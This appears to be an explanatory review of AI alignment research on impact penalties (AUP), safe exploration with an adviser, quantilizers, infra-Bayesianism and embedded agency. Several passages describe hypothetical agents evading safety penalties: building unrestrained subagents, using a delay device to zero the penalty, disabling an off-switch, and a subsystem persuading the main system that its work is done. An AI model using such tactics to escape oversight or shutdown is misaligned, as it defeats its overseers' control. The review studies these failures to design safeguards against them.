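The agent could not learn values for 30 random goals in such a large world, so it used only one. It first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each observation into a single number, which became the reward for that goal. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue the goal and another 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty, whose weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1. Two of the tasks used a slightly different schedule. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

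| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, few green cells | higher | 28% |
| Building patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Building patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Removing red cells | about the same | about 75% |

A cruder penalty for any difference from the starting state often led to fewer side effects. Green cells stayed still in three of the four tasks, so penalising change was close to the researchers' measure of side effects. But the cruder penalty made agents less effective, and when yellow cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned no reward.

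AUP allows more freedom because it penalises reversible changes only lightly. Turner and colleagues proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent can move between two states in at most *k* steps each way, any goal's attainable value differs between those states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With their γ of 0.97, moving a crate that the agent can put back in three steps changes any goal's attainable value by at most 2.9, out of a possible 33.3.

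These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. The researchers mostly tested each agent on the eight levels it had trained on, and side effects tended to increase when agents trained on more levels. The results also varied with the choice of levels. With a final weight of 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

In the gridworld study, more test goals meant fewer side effects, but in SafeLife four or eight goals did worse than one. Turner and colleagues could not explain this. They also suspected that the penalty might be helping the agent learn the task, since the agent learned faster once the penalty began. If so, part of the improvement may come from something other than preserved options.

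### What the agent should compare itself with

Every impact measure needs a baseline, which is the situation the agent compares the results of its actions with. The simplest baseline is the starting state, but the world also changes without the agent. An agent penalised for any difference from the starting state therefore has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause, such as the ticking of a clock. In the gridworld study, an agent with this baseline stopped a moving pallet.

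A second option is to compare the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. This leads to *offsetting*, where the agent does its task and then undoes the effects. A robot earns its reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, but the vase would have broken without the robot, so the robot is penalised for as long as the vase is intact. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. For the same reason, an agent might cure someone of a fatal disease and then kill the patient.

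AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the robot has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the robot has no reason to put it back. *Towards a New Impact Measure* also proves that an agent cannot reduce its total penalty by undoing an earlier action, because each step's penalty is zero or more. But this means the agent also has no reason to clean up after itself. If it breaks a vase by accident, AUP compares its next action with doing nothing when the vase is already broken.

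The step-by-step comparison can also miss delayed effects. In the off-switch world, an agent that does nothing on the first step can still disable the switch on the second. With a test goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on and a γ of 0.996, disabling the switch at once has a value of 250 and waiting one step has a value of 249. The penalty is only 1, although the agent is choosing between staying on indefinitely and shutting down. This is why AUP without planning failed the test. The planning version simulated doing nothing for several steps, which led to shutdown, so it gave a large penalty for avoiding shutdown.

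It also matters what people would do if the agent did nothing. In the comments on *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, Turner pointed out that people would probably conclude the design had failed and try another. Everitt and Hutter's default policy had the same problem with confused programmers.

Penalising gains in ability was controversial too. Turner wanted this penalty because a robot that hides from its operators can pursue its goals better than one that lets them switch it off. One commenter replied that the gridworld's off-switch could just as well be an obstacle that the designers would want the agent to remove. AUP treats both cases alike, and the agent would need more information to tell them apart.

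### Subagents and other ways round the penalty

The penalty itself uses the agent's ability to pursue a few test goals as a proxy for everything people want the agent to leave alone. A capable agent might do great harm without changing that ability.

The robot could, for instance, build a second agent that pursues the original reward without any penalty. If this agent obeyed the robot, the robot could achieve far more than before and would be penalised for the increase. So the robot builds one that takes no orders and leaves the robot enough space and materials to pursue its test goals as well as it could have anyway. The robot then incurs almost no penalty, and nothing limits what the second agent does to the rest of the world.

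A commenter on Turner's September post imagined a subagent that kills everyone and replaces them with robots that behave as the people would have. If the test goals are all about human behaviour, they remain about as attainable as before. The commenter concluded that AUP depended crucially on a good set of goals. Designers could add goals to the set, but random goals were appealing because nobody would have to work out which ones mattered.

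Turner later favoured penalising the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal. This deals with the simplest kind of subagent, a machine that produces more of the original reward, because such a machine makes the agent better able to get that reward.

Another commenter described a trick that might get round even this. Suppose an agent has a 100-step plan to seize control, and seizing control would help with every goal. Normally, each step of the plan brings control one step closer than doing nothing would, so the agent incurs a small penalty. The agent therefore builds a device that will delay it by one step unless it pauses at least once. Now it loses one step whether it pauses or keeps working, so both options lead to control at the same time and the penalty for working is zero.

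The planning version of AUP would defeat this device. It compares working for one step and then waiting a long time with waiting from the start. The agent pauses in both cases, so the device never delays it, and the step of work counts towards the penalty again. But designers would have to anticipate other tricks too.

### Very capable systems

Turner doubted from the start that whitelisting would work for a very capable AI, though he thought it useful in the short and medium term. Demski objected to the second claim because he feared that methods which stop today's robots from breaking vases would give people a false sense of security, since a very intelligent system could find harmful plans with a low measured impact. Turner replied that most safety research is incremental, and that readers who worked through the failures of whitelisting with him might see how deep the problem was. Demski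 later apologised for being hard on a newcomer.

Another reader asked Turner what use a low-impact agent would be if someone told it to make money or win a war. Such tasks unavoidably change a great deal, and an AI that knew which changes people would accept would not need a separate penalty. Turner answered that the designers may be wrong about what their AI has learned. He wanted an impact measure, like an off-switch, as an extra precaution. *Four Ways An Impact Measure Could Help Alignment* replies similarly to critics who expect impact measures to do things they were never meant to do.

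One critic noted that a constant penalty of 1.01 would meet all but one of the criteria Turner had set for a good impact measure. An AUP agent never chooses an action whose scaled penalty is above 1, so with this penalty it would do nothing. The critic thought it would be hard for any measure to prevent every catastrophe, make no assumptions about human values and still leave the agent useful.

Turner's plan to increase the allowance gradually works only if the agent becomes useful before it becomes dangerous. The gridworld and SafeLife agents did so at some settings, but the worst they could do was disturb a few cells. If an agent could persuade people or build machines, the smallest allowance that made it useful might already make it dangerous.

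In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the penalty to agents built on language models. They replaced the attainable values with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller models, and penalised actions whose scores differed from those of a cautious default. They also adjusted the penalty's weight automatically. With a target of one violation in 20 actions and a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.095 after each violation and falls by 0.005 after each safe action. In their experiments, weaker overseers restrained a stronger model that was deliberately misaligned, and the violation rates came close to the targets. These results show that the form of Turner's penalty is useful beyond gridworlds, but they don't test his central idea, because the overseers do not estimate what the agent could achieve.

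### Turner's later assessment

About a year after the September post, Turner wrote that it had not communicated his main ideas well and began a new series of posts to explain them. He now thought the worst thing about goal-directed agents was their tendency to seek power, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of it. An agent penalised for gaining power would have less reason to harm people, even if its designers knew nothing about human values. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), still presents AUP as a success in small gridworlds and in the Game of Life. He offered AUP as something people might use without a full solution to alignment.

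Turner has since rejected an assumption behind both prize-winning measures. In notes on his website's copies of the posts, he warns that the posts treat reward functions as if they specified an agent's goals, which he considers a serious misconception. He now thinks rewards during training strengthen or weaken whatever produced the agent's behaviour.

The SafeLife measurements are still valid, because they record what the agents did. But Turner's proofs about which actions an AUP agent will choose, like Everitt and Hutter's theory, apply only to an agent that really maximises its score.

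## Learning without irreversible mistakes: Kosoy's three winning entries

Turner's best gridworld agents had perfect models of their worlds, so they could work out that a crate pushed into a corner would get stuck, without having to push it there. An agent that starts without such a model usually has to learn by trying things. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, studied how an agent can learn when it cannot undo some of its actions. Her work won an award in each of the first three rounds.

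### Regret and traps

Learning theorists judge a learner by its regret. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines regret as the expected total reward of the best policy for an environment, minus the total reward the learner can expect to collect there. Some regret is unavoidable. Suppose one lever pays out 60% of the time and another 40%, and a learner pulls the worse lever 50 times before it is sure which is better. It loses ten payouts on average, which is a sixth of what it could have won in 100 rounds but a negligible share of what it could win in a million. A *regret bound* is a proven limit on regret. If the share of reward lost shrinks towards zero as the time horizon grows, the learner has learned its environment.

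A *trap* is a mistake that permanently lowers what an agent can achieve. In Kosoy's example, an agent receives a reward of 1 per round until it takes action *b*, after which it receives 0 forever. Action *a* is safe. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles. An agent that does not know which environment it is in must choose on the first round, before it can learn which action is the trap. If it takes *a* with probability *p*, it loses almost everything with probability 1 − *p* in the first environment and with probability *p* in the second. One of these probabilities is at least ½, so in at least one environment the agent loses at least about half of the reward on average, however long it runs.

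Most regret bounds avoid the problem, in some cases because researchers assume there are no traps. Other researchers divide time into episodes and either reset the world after each one or stop counting the harm done in earlier ones, so a learner can fall into a trap and still have low regret. Kosoy pointed out that algorithms that explore at random eventually enter every trap they encounter. This may be acceptable in a video game, but not for a spacecraft or a surgical robot that nobody can train reliably in simulation.

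### Asking an adviser

An agent that cannot safely learn by exploring needs another source of knowledge. In *delegative reinforcement learning*, the subject of Kosoy's round 1 award, that source is an adviser, such as a human operator. At each step, the agent either acts or delegates to the adviser, then sees what the adviser did and what happened. In the two-action example, the agent needs to delegate only once. The adviser takes the safe action, and the agent rules out the environment in which that action would have been a trap.

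Kosoy calls an adviser *sane* if the adviser never takes an action that reduces what is achievable in the long run and, in every situation, has at least some small probability ε of taking one of the best long-term actions. In a room where every lever is safe, someone who pulls levers at random is sane. An agent that always delegated to this person would do badly, so it has to learn for itself which lever is best.

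This assumption was already weaker than Kosoy's earlier one. In an earlier version, only the adviser could see the rewards, and it had to choose the best action more often than any other. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* drops that requirement but lets the agent see the rewards too.

The 2019 paper also assumes a finite number of states and a finite list of *N* hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and how the adviser behaves in it, and one of them must be true. The agent then works as follows:

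1. At the start of each interval, it picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to the hypothesis's current probability, and plans as if it were true.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates the probabilities after each round and discards any hypothesis that falls below a threshold η.

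Suppose a robot has two equally likely hypotheses about a red lever. Either the lever is the best choice and the adviser pulls it 10% of the time, or it is a trap and the adviser never pulls it. The robot delegates whenever it would otherwise pull the lever. If the adviser pulls it once, the lever must be safe. Each time the adviser does something else, the odds that the lever is safe fall by a tenth. With a threshold of 0.01, the robot gives up on the lever after at most 44 delegations.

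Kosoy's proof generalises this. Each delegation gives the agent, on average, at least roughly η × ε of information. The agent's initial uncertainty between *N* equally likely hypotheses is ln *N*, and it cannot learn more than that, so it delegates at most about ln *N* / (ηε) times on average. A similar argument limits how much reward the agent loses by following a wrong hypothesis, because if it gets less reward than it would by following the right one, the rewards it sees are evidence about which hypothesis is true.

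With suitable settings, the share of reward lost is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^¼, and the number of delegations grows like 1/(1 − γ)^¼. The agent's time horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the limit on the share lost falls to a tenth and the number of delegations rises tenfold, so the adviser has to act on a smaller fraction of rounds.

The bound is weak when the number of hypotheses, *N*, is large. It grows slightly faster than *N* to the power 1.5, so going from 10 to 1,000 hypotheses makes it over 1,000 times as large. Other things being equal, the horizon would have to be more than a trillion times as long to offset this. A real learner might do much better than the bound, but Kosoy's theorem does not guarantee it.

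The theorem also does not rule out disaster completely. The agent discards unlikely hypotheses, so it may discard the true one and then walk into a trap. The chance of discarding the true hypothesis is at most about η × *N*, which becomes small when the horizon is long enough to allow a low threshold.

MIRI's *New paper* (2019) describes two extensions that Kosoy left out of the workshop paper. The first treats harmful self-modification and, under further assumptions, reward corruption as traps for the agent to avoid. The second lets the agent mitigate catastrophes that the adviser could not. Kosoy herself had called her original conditions on the adviser "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". They also made the model useless for her ultimate goal, an AI that prevents catastrophes, because they assumed the adviser could already avoid every catastrophe alone.

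### Picking from the best few

An adviser who would take a fatal action even once in a billion rounds does not count as sane. *Quantilizers*, the subject of Kosoy's second award, need only a source of actions that is rarely harmful. Jessica Taylor introduced them in 2015 to address extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy fails at extreme values.

The designers start with a distribution over actions that they trust, such as the distribution of actions people would choose. The quantilizer ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities. With *q* = 1 it imitates people, and as *q* shrinks it becomes more like an agent that maximises the proxy.

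Suppose an action *a* has probability P(*a*) under the trusted distribution and does harm C(*a*), which is never negative and which nobody knows how to measure. The quantilizer gives each action in the top fraction a probability of P(*a*)/*q*, and every other action a probability of 0. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so

expected harm ≤ Σ (P(a)/q) × C(a) = (1/q) × (expected harm under the trusted distribution).

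If the trusted distribution has an expected harm of 0.001 and *q* is 0.01, the ceiling is 0.1. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely plans, of which ten do harm of 1 and the rest do none. The top 1% contains 100 plans. If all ten harmful plans are among them, the quantilizer picks a harmful one 10% of the time, so its expected harm is 0.1. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring plan might do harm every time. But with *q* = 0.001, the quantilizer would choose among only ten plans, and all ten could be harmful.

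The bound gets much worse if a quantilizer makes one decision after another. Suppose a robot makes ten decisions in a row and picks from the top half each time. Each choice can double an action's probability, so a sequence of ten can become 1,024 times as likely. If the original expected harm was 0.001, the ceiling rises above 1 and the guarantee is useless. The robot could instead rank whole plans and pick once from the top half, which keeps the ceiling at 0.002. But with ten options at each step, it would have ten billion plans to rank.

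*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* offers a way round this for Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are models where the next state depends only on the current state and action. Kosoy replaced the general harm with an unknown reward penalty whose expected total is small under the trusted policy. The expected penalty then depends on how often the agent is in each state and what it does there, rather than on the exact sequence. If people would have the robot on the stairs for one step in 1,000 and *q* is 0.01, the robot may spend up to one step in ten there.

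Kosoy proved that the best policy of this kind needs no memory of the past. With the usual discounting by γ, it can also follow the same rule at every step. She gave an algorithm that finds this policy to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) then showed how to find it exactly. Quantilizing is therefore not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation in these models. These results require harm to depend on individual states and actions. If two steps are harmful only in combination, the designers must include the first step in the description of the state.

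The guarantee also depends on the quality of the trusted distribution. Designers who want the robot to act like a careful person would probably have to train a model to predict that person, and a model that has seen few similar situations may give some probability to actions the person would never take. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* shows that a related safeguard, the KL penalty used in training language models, does not reliably control an advanced agent when the trusted policy is a Bayesian prediction of someone's behaviour. The same problem can also affect quantilizers. When *q* is 0.01, an action that the person would never take, but that has a 0.1% chance under the model, can become 100 times as likely.

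A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* had a similar worry about repeated quantilizing. He thought a quantilizer was safe as long as it resembled a slightly lucky human, but that pushing it further would produce an unaligned intelligence that picked human-like actions because they served its own purposes. He added that, according to Kosoy, one version of delegative learning avoids this by having the human estimate how good the outcomes would be.

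### The research agenda

Kosoy's third entry, *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda*, set out the programme behind these results. The essay, which she said the prize had prompted, contains no new theorems. Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave it first prize in round 3 because it was much more accessible than earlier writing on the subject, had many promising ideas for future research, and explained why she was working on these problems.

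Kosoy thought a solution to alignment had to rest on rigorous mathematics. People might get only one attempt at building a very capable AI safely, so they would have little chance to test their assumptions. Experiments on weaker systems could help, but without a theory it would be hard to know whether the results applied to stronger ones. She wanted to start with grossly simplified models, prove what an agent can achieve in them, and then remove the simplifications one at a time.

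*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her later account of the programme, compares this to cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure does not protect someone who uses a birthday as a password, but it lets people concentrate on checking the assumptions instead of trusting a long series of informal arguments.

The plan depends on there being a useful theory to find. Kosoy thought that intelligence, unlike the coastline of Africa, was a natural concept that a simple equation would describe. She thought the same of values, even if they were slightly vague. The sun's centre of mass is also slightly vague, because nobody has decided exactly which particles belong to the sun, but astronomers can still calculate with it.

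The essay divides the open problems into four groups.

*A theory of general intelligence.* Kosoy wanted a definition of intelligence without the defects of Hutter's AIXI. AIXI has no useful regret bound because its hypotheses include environments with traps. It also assumes that nothing in the environment can change its program, and its hypotheses exclude environments as complex as itself.

*Learning what people want.* An AI could infer people's goals from their behaviour, but people's abilities limit what they can demonstrate. In Kosoy's example, someone declines to play the chess champion Garry Kasparov for $100. An AI that could beat Kasparov cannot tell whether this person expected to lose, dislikes chess or doesn't want the money. Kosoy suggested letting the AI give advice. If a person changes course after hearing a good move, the AI has evidence that the person wanted to win. Since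 advice can manipulate people, the AI would first have to learn from a human adviser which kinds of advice are safe.

*Hostile agents inside the AI's reasoning.* A powerful learner might simulate other intelligent agents while it tests hypotheses, and one of them might try to influence its actions. Kosoy expected delegation to help here too. If a hostile hypothesis and an honest one imply different actions at a crucial moment, the learner asks its adviser and discards the hypothesis that predicted the wrong answer. She admitted that this might fail if the learner considered the hostile hypothesis overwhelmingly more likely.

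*Self-improvement.* An AI might improve its own program and then use its greater ability to improve the program again. Kosoy gave this low priority because she saw little rigorous support for the idea that it would lead to extremely rapid progress.

The essay also connects her first two winning entries. Kosoy proposed using the mathematics of quantilizers in delegative learning, so that the adviser could occasionally make serious mistakes. The agent would limit how far it departed from the adviser's behaviour. This would replace one of her least realistic assumptions, though someone would still have to estimate how often the adviser makes such mistakes.

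### Objections to the adviser and to the theory

One reader asked Kosoy why anyone should assume that an adviser exists who can avoid catastrophes and sometimes act optimally. To judge an AI's options, the adviser might need to understand much of what the AI knows. A person who takes over partway through the AI's plan is in a worse position than one who has acted alone from the start, even if they might have taken every earlier step themselves.

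Kosoy agreed that the problem was real. She suggested that the adviser keep a diary of their reasoning, which the AI would have to keep too. The reader gave the example of an AI building a nuclear reactor when its adviser doesn't understand reactors. Kosoy answered that the adviser would never build a reactor without reading an explanation first, so an AI restricted to what the adviser might do would have to write one. This works only if the adviser can tell a correct explanation from a merely persuasive one. Kosoy wanted a formal analysis of the idea but did not yet have one.

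The same reader doubted that regret bounds were the right goal. People did not learn to avoid nuclear war by trying it, and some choices allow no learning at all. If one of two buttons leads to heaven and the other to hell, and an agent cannot tell them apart without pressing one, it cannot guarantee a good result. The reader preferred to give an agent sensible initial beliefs and let it maximise expected utility, without requiring it to do well in every environment.

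Kosoy replied that an agent that learns can still reason. By learning she meant only that the agent does not know its environment at first. She also thought that good performance on average was too weak a standard. An agent that considers it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell will never lift the arm, and so never find out that it was wrong. She suspected that people avoid most traps because their world is fairly forgiving, and she wanted to state this as a mathematical assumption. The reader objected that the world is not forgiving enough for a theory to rely on this. Neither persuaded the other, but they agreed that a theory had to make some assumption about the world, because no algorithm can handle every possible set of traps.

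The objection that this work is far from neural networks is harder to answer. Kosoy's delegative learner keeps a list of hypotheses and checks each one before it acts. A network with billions of adjustable numbers has no such list, and theorists could not explain why training works as well as it does. Kosoy acknowledged this gap in 2018 but gave it a low priority because many academics were already working on it. She planned to establish first what any learner could achieve, and only later what a computer could do in a reasonable time. She used algorithms mainly to prove that a guarantee was possible, and was willing to discard them later.

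This is a fair reply to criticism of the algorithms themselves, but it does not help anyone decide whether a particular neural network is safe. In the 2023 account, Kosoy was still fairly optimistic that the programme would lead to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether it would come in time.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Delegative learning assumes that the true environment is on the agent's list of hypotheses. But no agent can completely describe the real world, which contains people, computers and other AIs. Kosoy had already sketched an answer to this problem in the 2018 essay, and she and Alexander Appel developed it into *infra-Bayesianism*.

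An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives every possible observation a probability. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some of them open. In the simplest version, it is a set Φ of possible environments, and the agent judges a policy π by the worst of them:

value of π = min over μ in Φ of the expected utility of π in μ

Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers. The first pays out half the time, and the agent knows only that the second pays out between 30% and 90% of the time. A Bayesian who considers every figure in that range equally likely expects 60% and pulls the second lever. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst case, 30%, and pulls the first. Its hypothesis can be true without being complete, so the agent may be able to learn the predictable parts of a world too complex to model in full. But if a hypothesis rules out too little, every action has the same worst case, and the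 agent has no reason to prefer one to another.

Kosoy complained in the 2023 account that people often confused infra-Bayesianism with the whole agenda. Traps were still on her list of unsolved problems. She gave an example of how learning can fail even without traps. An agent earns its reward by typing a password and can start again after each mistake. A 20-bit password is quick to describe and type, but it has about a million possible values. A good regret bound therefore cannot depend only on how simple the environment is and how quickly the agent can move around in it.

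She expected the 2023 account to help people competing for a new prize. ALTER, an Israeli non-profit, had offered $50,000, nearly as much as the AI Alignment Prize paid across all four rounds combined, for the best substantial contribution to the agenda submitted before 1 October 2023. The new prize's terms were much stricter. Entries had to contribute to the mathematical theory of a listed topic, and each judge would score each of the three finalists from 0 to 4. The main prize required a total of at least 12 out of 16. ALTER also hoped to find researchers to hire who could work with little guidance. It has since marked submissions as closed on the announcement but has not added a result.

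Later work has concentrated on proving what infra-Bayesian learners can do. Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), studies an agent that repeatedly chooses between options, like a gambler at a row of slot machines. Each option has a fixed set of possible probability distributions, which the agent does not know at first. On each round, an adversary chooses one distribution from the set. Kosoy measured regret against the best result the agent could guarantee if it knew the sets, and proved an upper bound on this regret for certain kinds of problem. She saw the thesis mainly as evidence that infra-Bayesianism was a viable approach.

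Kosoy's *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment researchers* (2025) is a recorded course for people who wanted to join the programme but lacked the background. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026) put the theory into working agents for problems of finite size. Comparing agents on worst-case robustness favours infra-Bayesian ones, which plan for the worst case, so the result is stronger evidence that the method can run than that it is better in general.

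*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (October 2026) studies computing time for problems much like those in Kosoy's thesis. Its learner has to discover the sets of distributions, but it is measured only against the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, which is an easier target than the best hypothesis in hindsight. These slot-machine problems contain no traps, because a bad choice does not limit what the learner can choose on the next round. Even an efficient algorithm for them would therefore not solve the problem that delegative learning was meant to address.

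## Agents that reason about themselves and about each other

In most models of reinforcement learning, such as Kosoy's, nothing in the world can read the learner's program, copy it or predict what it will do. Real AI systems run on computers inside the world they act on, so people and other programs can do all three. Demski and Garrabrant, Oesterheld, Mennen and Baumann each won awards for work on the problems this creates.

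### Alexei and Emmy

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2018) explain the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She has no controller and is too small to hold an accurate model of everything around her. She is also made of the same kind of stuff as the rest of the world, so she can alter herself or break.

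Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical version of Alexei, since none of the environments it considers could contain AIXI itself. Demski and Garrabrant wanted to understand Emmy as well as they understood Alexei, and divided what they did not understand into four problems:

- *Decision theory*: how can an agent compare its options when its own choice is just another fact about the world?
- *Embedded world-models*: how can it model a world larger than itself?
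- *Robust delegation*: how can it trust a more capable successor, including its own future self?
- *Subsystem alignment*: how can it keep its own parts from working against it?

Demski and Garrabrant turned the prize-winning sequence into a paper, *Embedded Agency* (2019). They substantially updated all versions in August 2020, so the current text contains material the judges never saw.

### The five-and-ten problem

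An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should obviously take the $10. But an agent that knows its own program may know in advance which bill it will take, and then it is hard to say what it should believe would happen if it took the other. If it is certain that it will take the $10, the probability of taking the $5 is 0, and the usual formula for what would happen given the $5 divides 0 by 0.

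Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent that reasons by proof can fail in a worse way than by getting stuck. Their agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof of such a statement with *x* greater than *y*, and otherwise it takes the $10.

In formal logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. So "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" is true of any agent that takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The argument then runs as follows:

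1. Suppose there is a proof of P. Given enough time, the agent finds it.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent's program makes it take the $5.
3. The agent gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
4. Therefore, if there is a proof of P, then P is true. The agent can prove this itself, because it knows its own program.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, holds that a system that can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P.
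6. So the agent proves P and takes the $5.

The agent can also prove that taking the $10 would get it $10, but this does not contradict P. Together, the two statements imply only that the agent will not take the $10, which is true. More thinking cannot correct its choice, because it has made no logical mistake.

Several repairs help only partly. For example, the agent could look for short proofs first and act on the first one that compares the two bills. It would then take the $10 here, because the sensible proof is very short. But if the same choice were part of a more complicated world, the misleading proof could be shorter.

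Another idea is to make the agent slightly unsure of its own behaviour. Suppose it always turns left, and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It will expect turning right to go badly, since a damaged agent does other things badly too. It may therefore always turn left without having learned anything about what is on the right.

The agent could also try each action at random now and then. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's program. The applicant might gain from a single random theft, because the interviewer cannot foresee it, but the interviewer would never hire an applicant with a policy of stealing. Random trials therefore mislead the agent about what happens when it acts that way as a rule.

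### Keeping a secret

A related difficulty arises in a card game where a player draws a high or low card and may show it to her opponent. The opponent then states a probability *p* that the card is high, and the player loses *p*² dollars. If she never shows a card, the opponent always says one half and she loses 25 cents each time. Once she has drawn a low card, showing it seems better, because *p* is then 0 and she loses nothing. But an opponent who knows that she shows her low cards will take a hidden card to be high, so she loses $1 on every high card, an average of 50 cents per game.

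She therefore does better by deciding in advance to hide every card, although this costs her 25 cents each time the card is low. Wei Dai, another winner in round 4, had proposed *updateless decision theory* in 2009. Under this theory, an agent does whatever it would have committed to before it saw anything. Demski and Garrabrant considered it an elegant solution to many such problems. But it assumes that the earlier self could foresee every situation, which is impossible for an agent smaller than its world.

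### Models of a larger world

The strongest guarantees for Bayesian reasoning, like Kosoy's for delegative learning, assume that the true world is among the reasoner's hypotheses. Suppose a reasoner is sure that a coin lands heads either one time in three or two times in three, but the coin is actually fair. Each head doubles the odds of the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. The reasoner is 99.9% sure of one wrong answer when heads are ten ahead and equally sure of the other when tails are ten ahead, and if the tosses never end, both will happen again and again.

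The reasoner will still predict nearly as well as the best hypothesis on its list, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent needs more than this to choose its actions well. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, which uses deliberately incomplete hypotheses, is one attempt to deal with the same problem.

Even an agent with the right description of the world may be unable to work out what follows from it. A standard Bayesian agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, including the billionth digit of pi. No real reasoner does, and no computable assignment of probabilities can agree with every consequence of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. In 2016, Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a partial answer, which requires only that nobody be able to exploit an agent's beliefs with bets based on quick calculations.

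An agent also has to include itself in its model of the world. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to drawing a map of an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else. The agent needs simplified models too, containing objects such as chairs, and everything people value seems to exist only at that level. If it adopts a better theory of physics that contains no such objects, it has to work out what its old goals now refer to.

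### Successors and subsystems

People who build an AI more intelligent than themselves have to trust it without being able to predict what it will do. An agent that expects to learn a lot has to trust its future self in the same way. For example, a driver plans a route to a new city but not every turn of the steering wheel, and relies on her later self for the rest.

It is hard to design a formal agent that trusts its own future conclusions. If the agent trusts them because it trusts its own reasoning in general, Löb's theorem makes it inconsistent. If it trusts its future self without a reason, it can put off a task forever, because each day it is confident that it will do the task later.

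Goodhart's law is also part of this problem, because a successor may pursue a proxy for the original goal. So is corrigibility, the willingness of an AI to let people correct it. Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build other quantilizers, so it may lose its caution the first time it improves itself.

The same problem can arise inside a single agent. Suppose a house-building system creates a subsystem whose goal covers only the stairs. The subsystem may take materials from the rest of the house, or learn to persuade the main system that the stairs are finished. The problem can also arise by accident when designers search through a huge number of programs and keep whichever does best. The winning program may itself search for ways to achieve a goal, and it can win even if that goal matches the designers' goal only during their search. Demski and Garrabrant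 compare this to evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who want many other things.

They also argue that testing cannot rule out the danger. Suppose designers want a program that prints only 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. They cannot understand the code, so they watch the output. Of all the programs of a given length that eventually print a 0, one takes the longest to do so. As the programs get longer, this maximum delay grows faster than any computable function, so no testing schedule that anyone could calculate would be enough for programs of every length. Averaging over all the programs does not help. This is a strong argument against relying on tests alone, but it assumes that the code is unreadable, and designers who could understand even part of a program might not have to wait.

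Demski and Garrabrant describe their subject as a puzzle about what agents are. They worry that developers will build powerful systems while still using confused concepts, but they do not expect a future AI to fail because it picks up the wrong banknote. This framing answers the complaint that no practical AI chooses by searching for proofs. It also makes the work hard for outsiders to judge, because the behaviour of actual systems provides little evidence for or against it.

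### Newcomb's problem and the overseer

The security guard's interviewer is a predictor. The best-known problem about predictors is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected the player to take both.

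| Player's choice | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under *evidential decision theory*, the player treats the choice as evidence about what is in the box. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box is worth $900,000 on average and taking both is worth $101,000, so the player should take one. Under *causal decision theory*, the player considers only what the choice can cause. The contents of the box are already fixed, and taking both boxes gives the player $1,000 more whether or not the money is there, so the player should take both.

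People who build an AI therefore have to ask which decision theory it will follow, even if they never chose one. Oesterheld's prize-winning draft was published as *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (2019). The paper considers an agent that tries to get the highest possible score from an overseer, who scores each action by estimating how well things have turned out. The agent may then follow one decision theory while the overseer's estimates rely on another.

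Oesterheld proved that what the overseer looks at determines whose theory guides the agent's choice. If the overseer sees how much money the agent won, the score depends on that amount, so the agent chooses by its own theory and the overseer's theory makes no difference.

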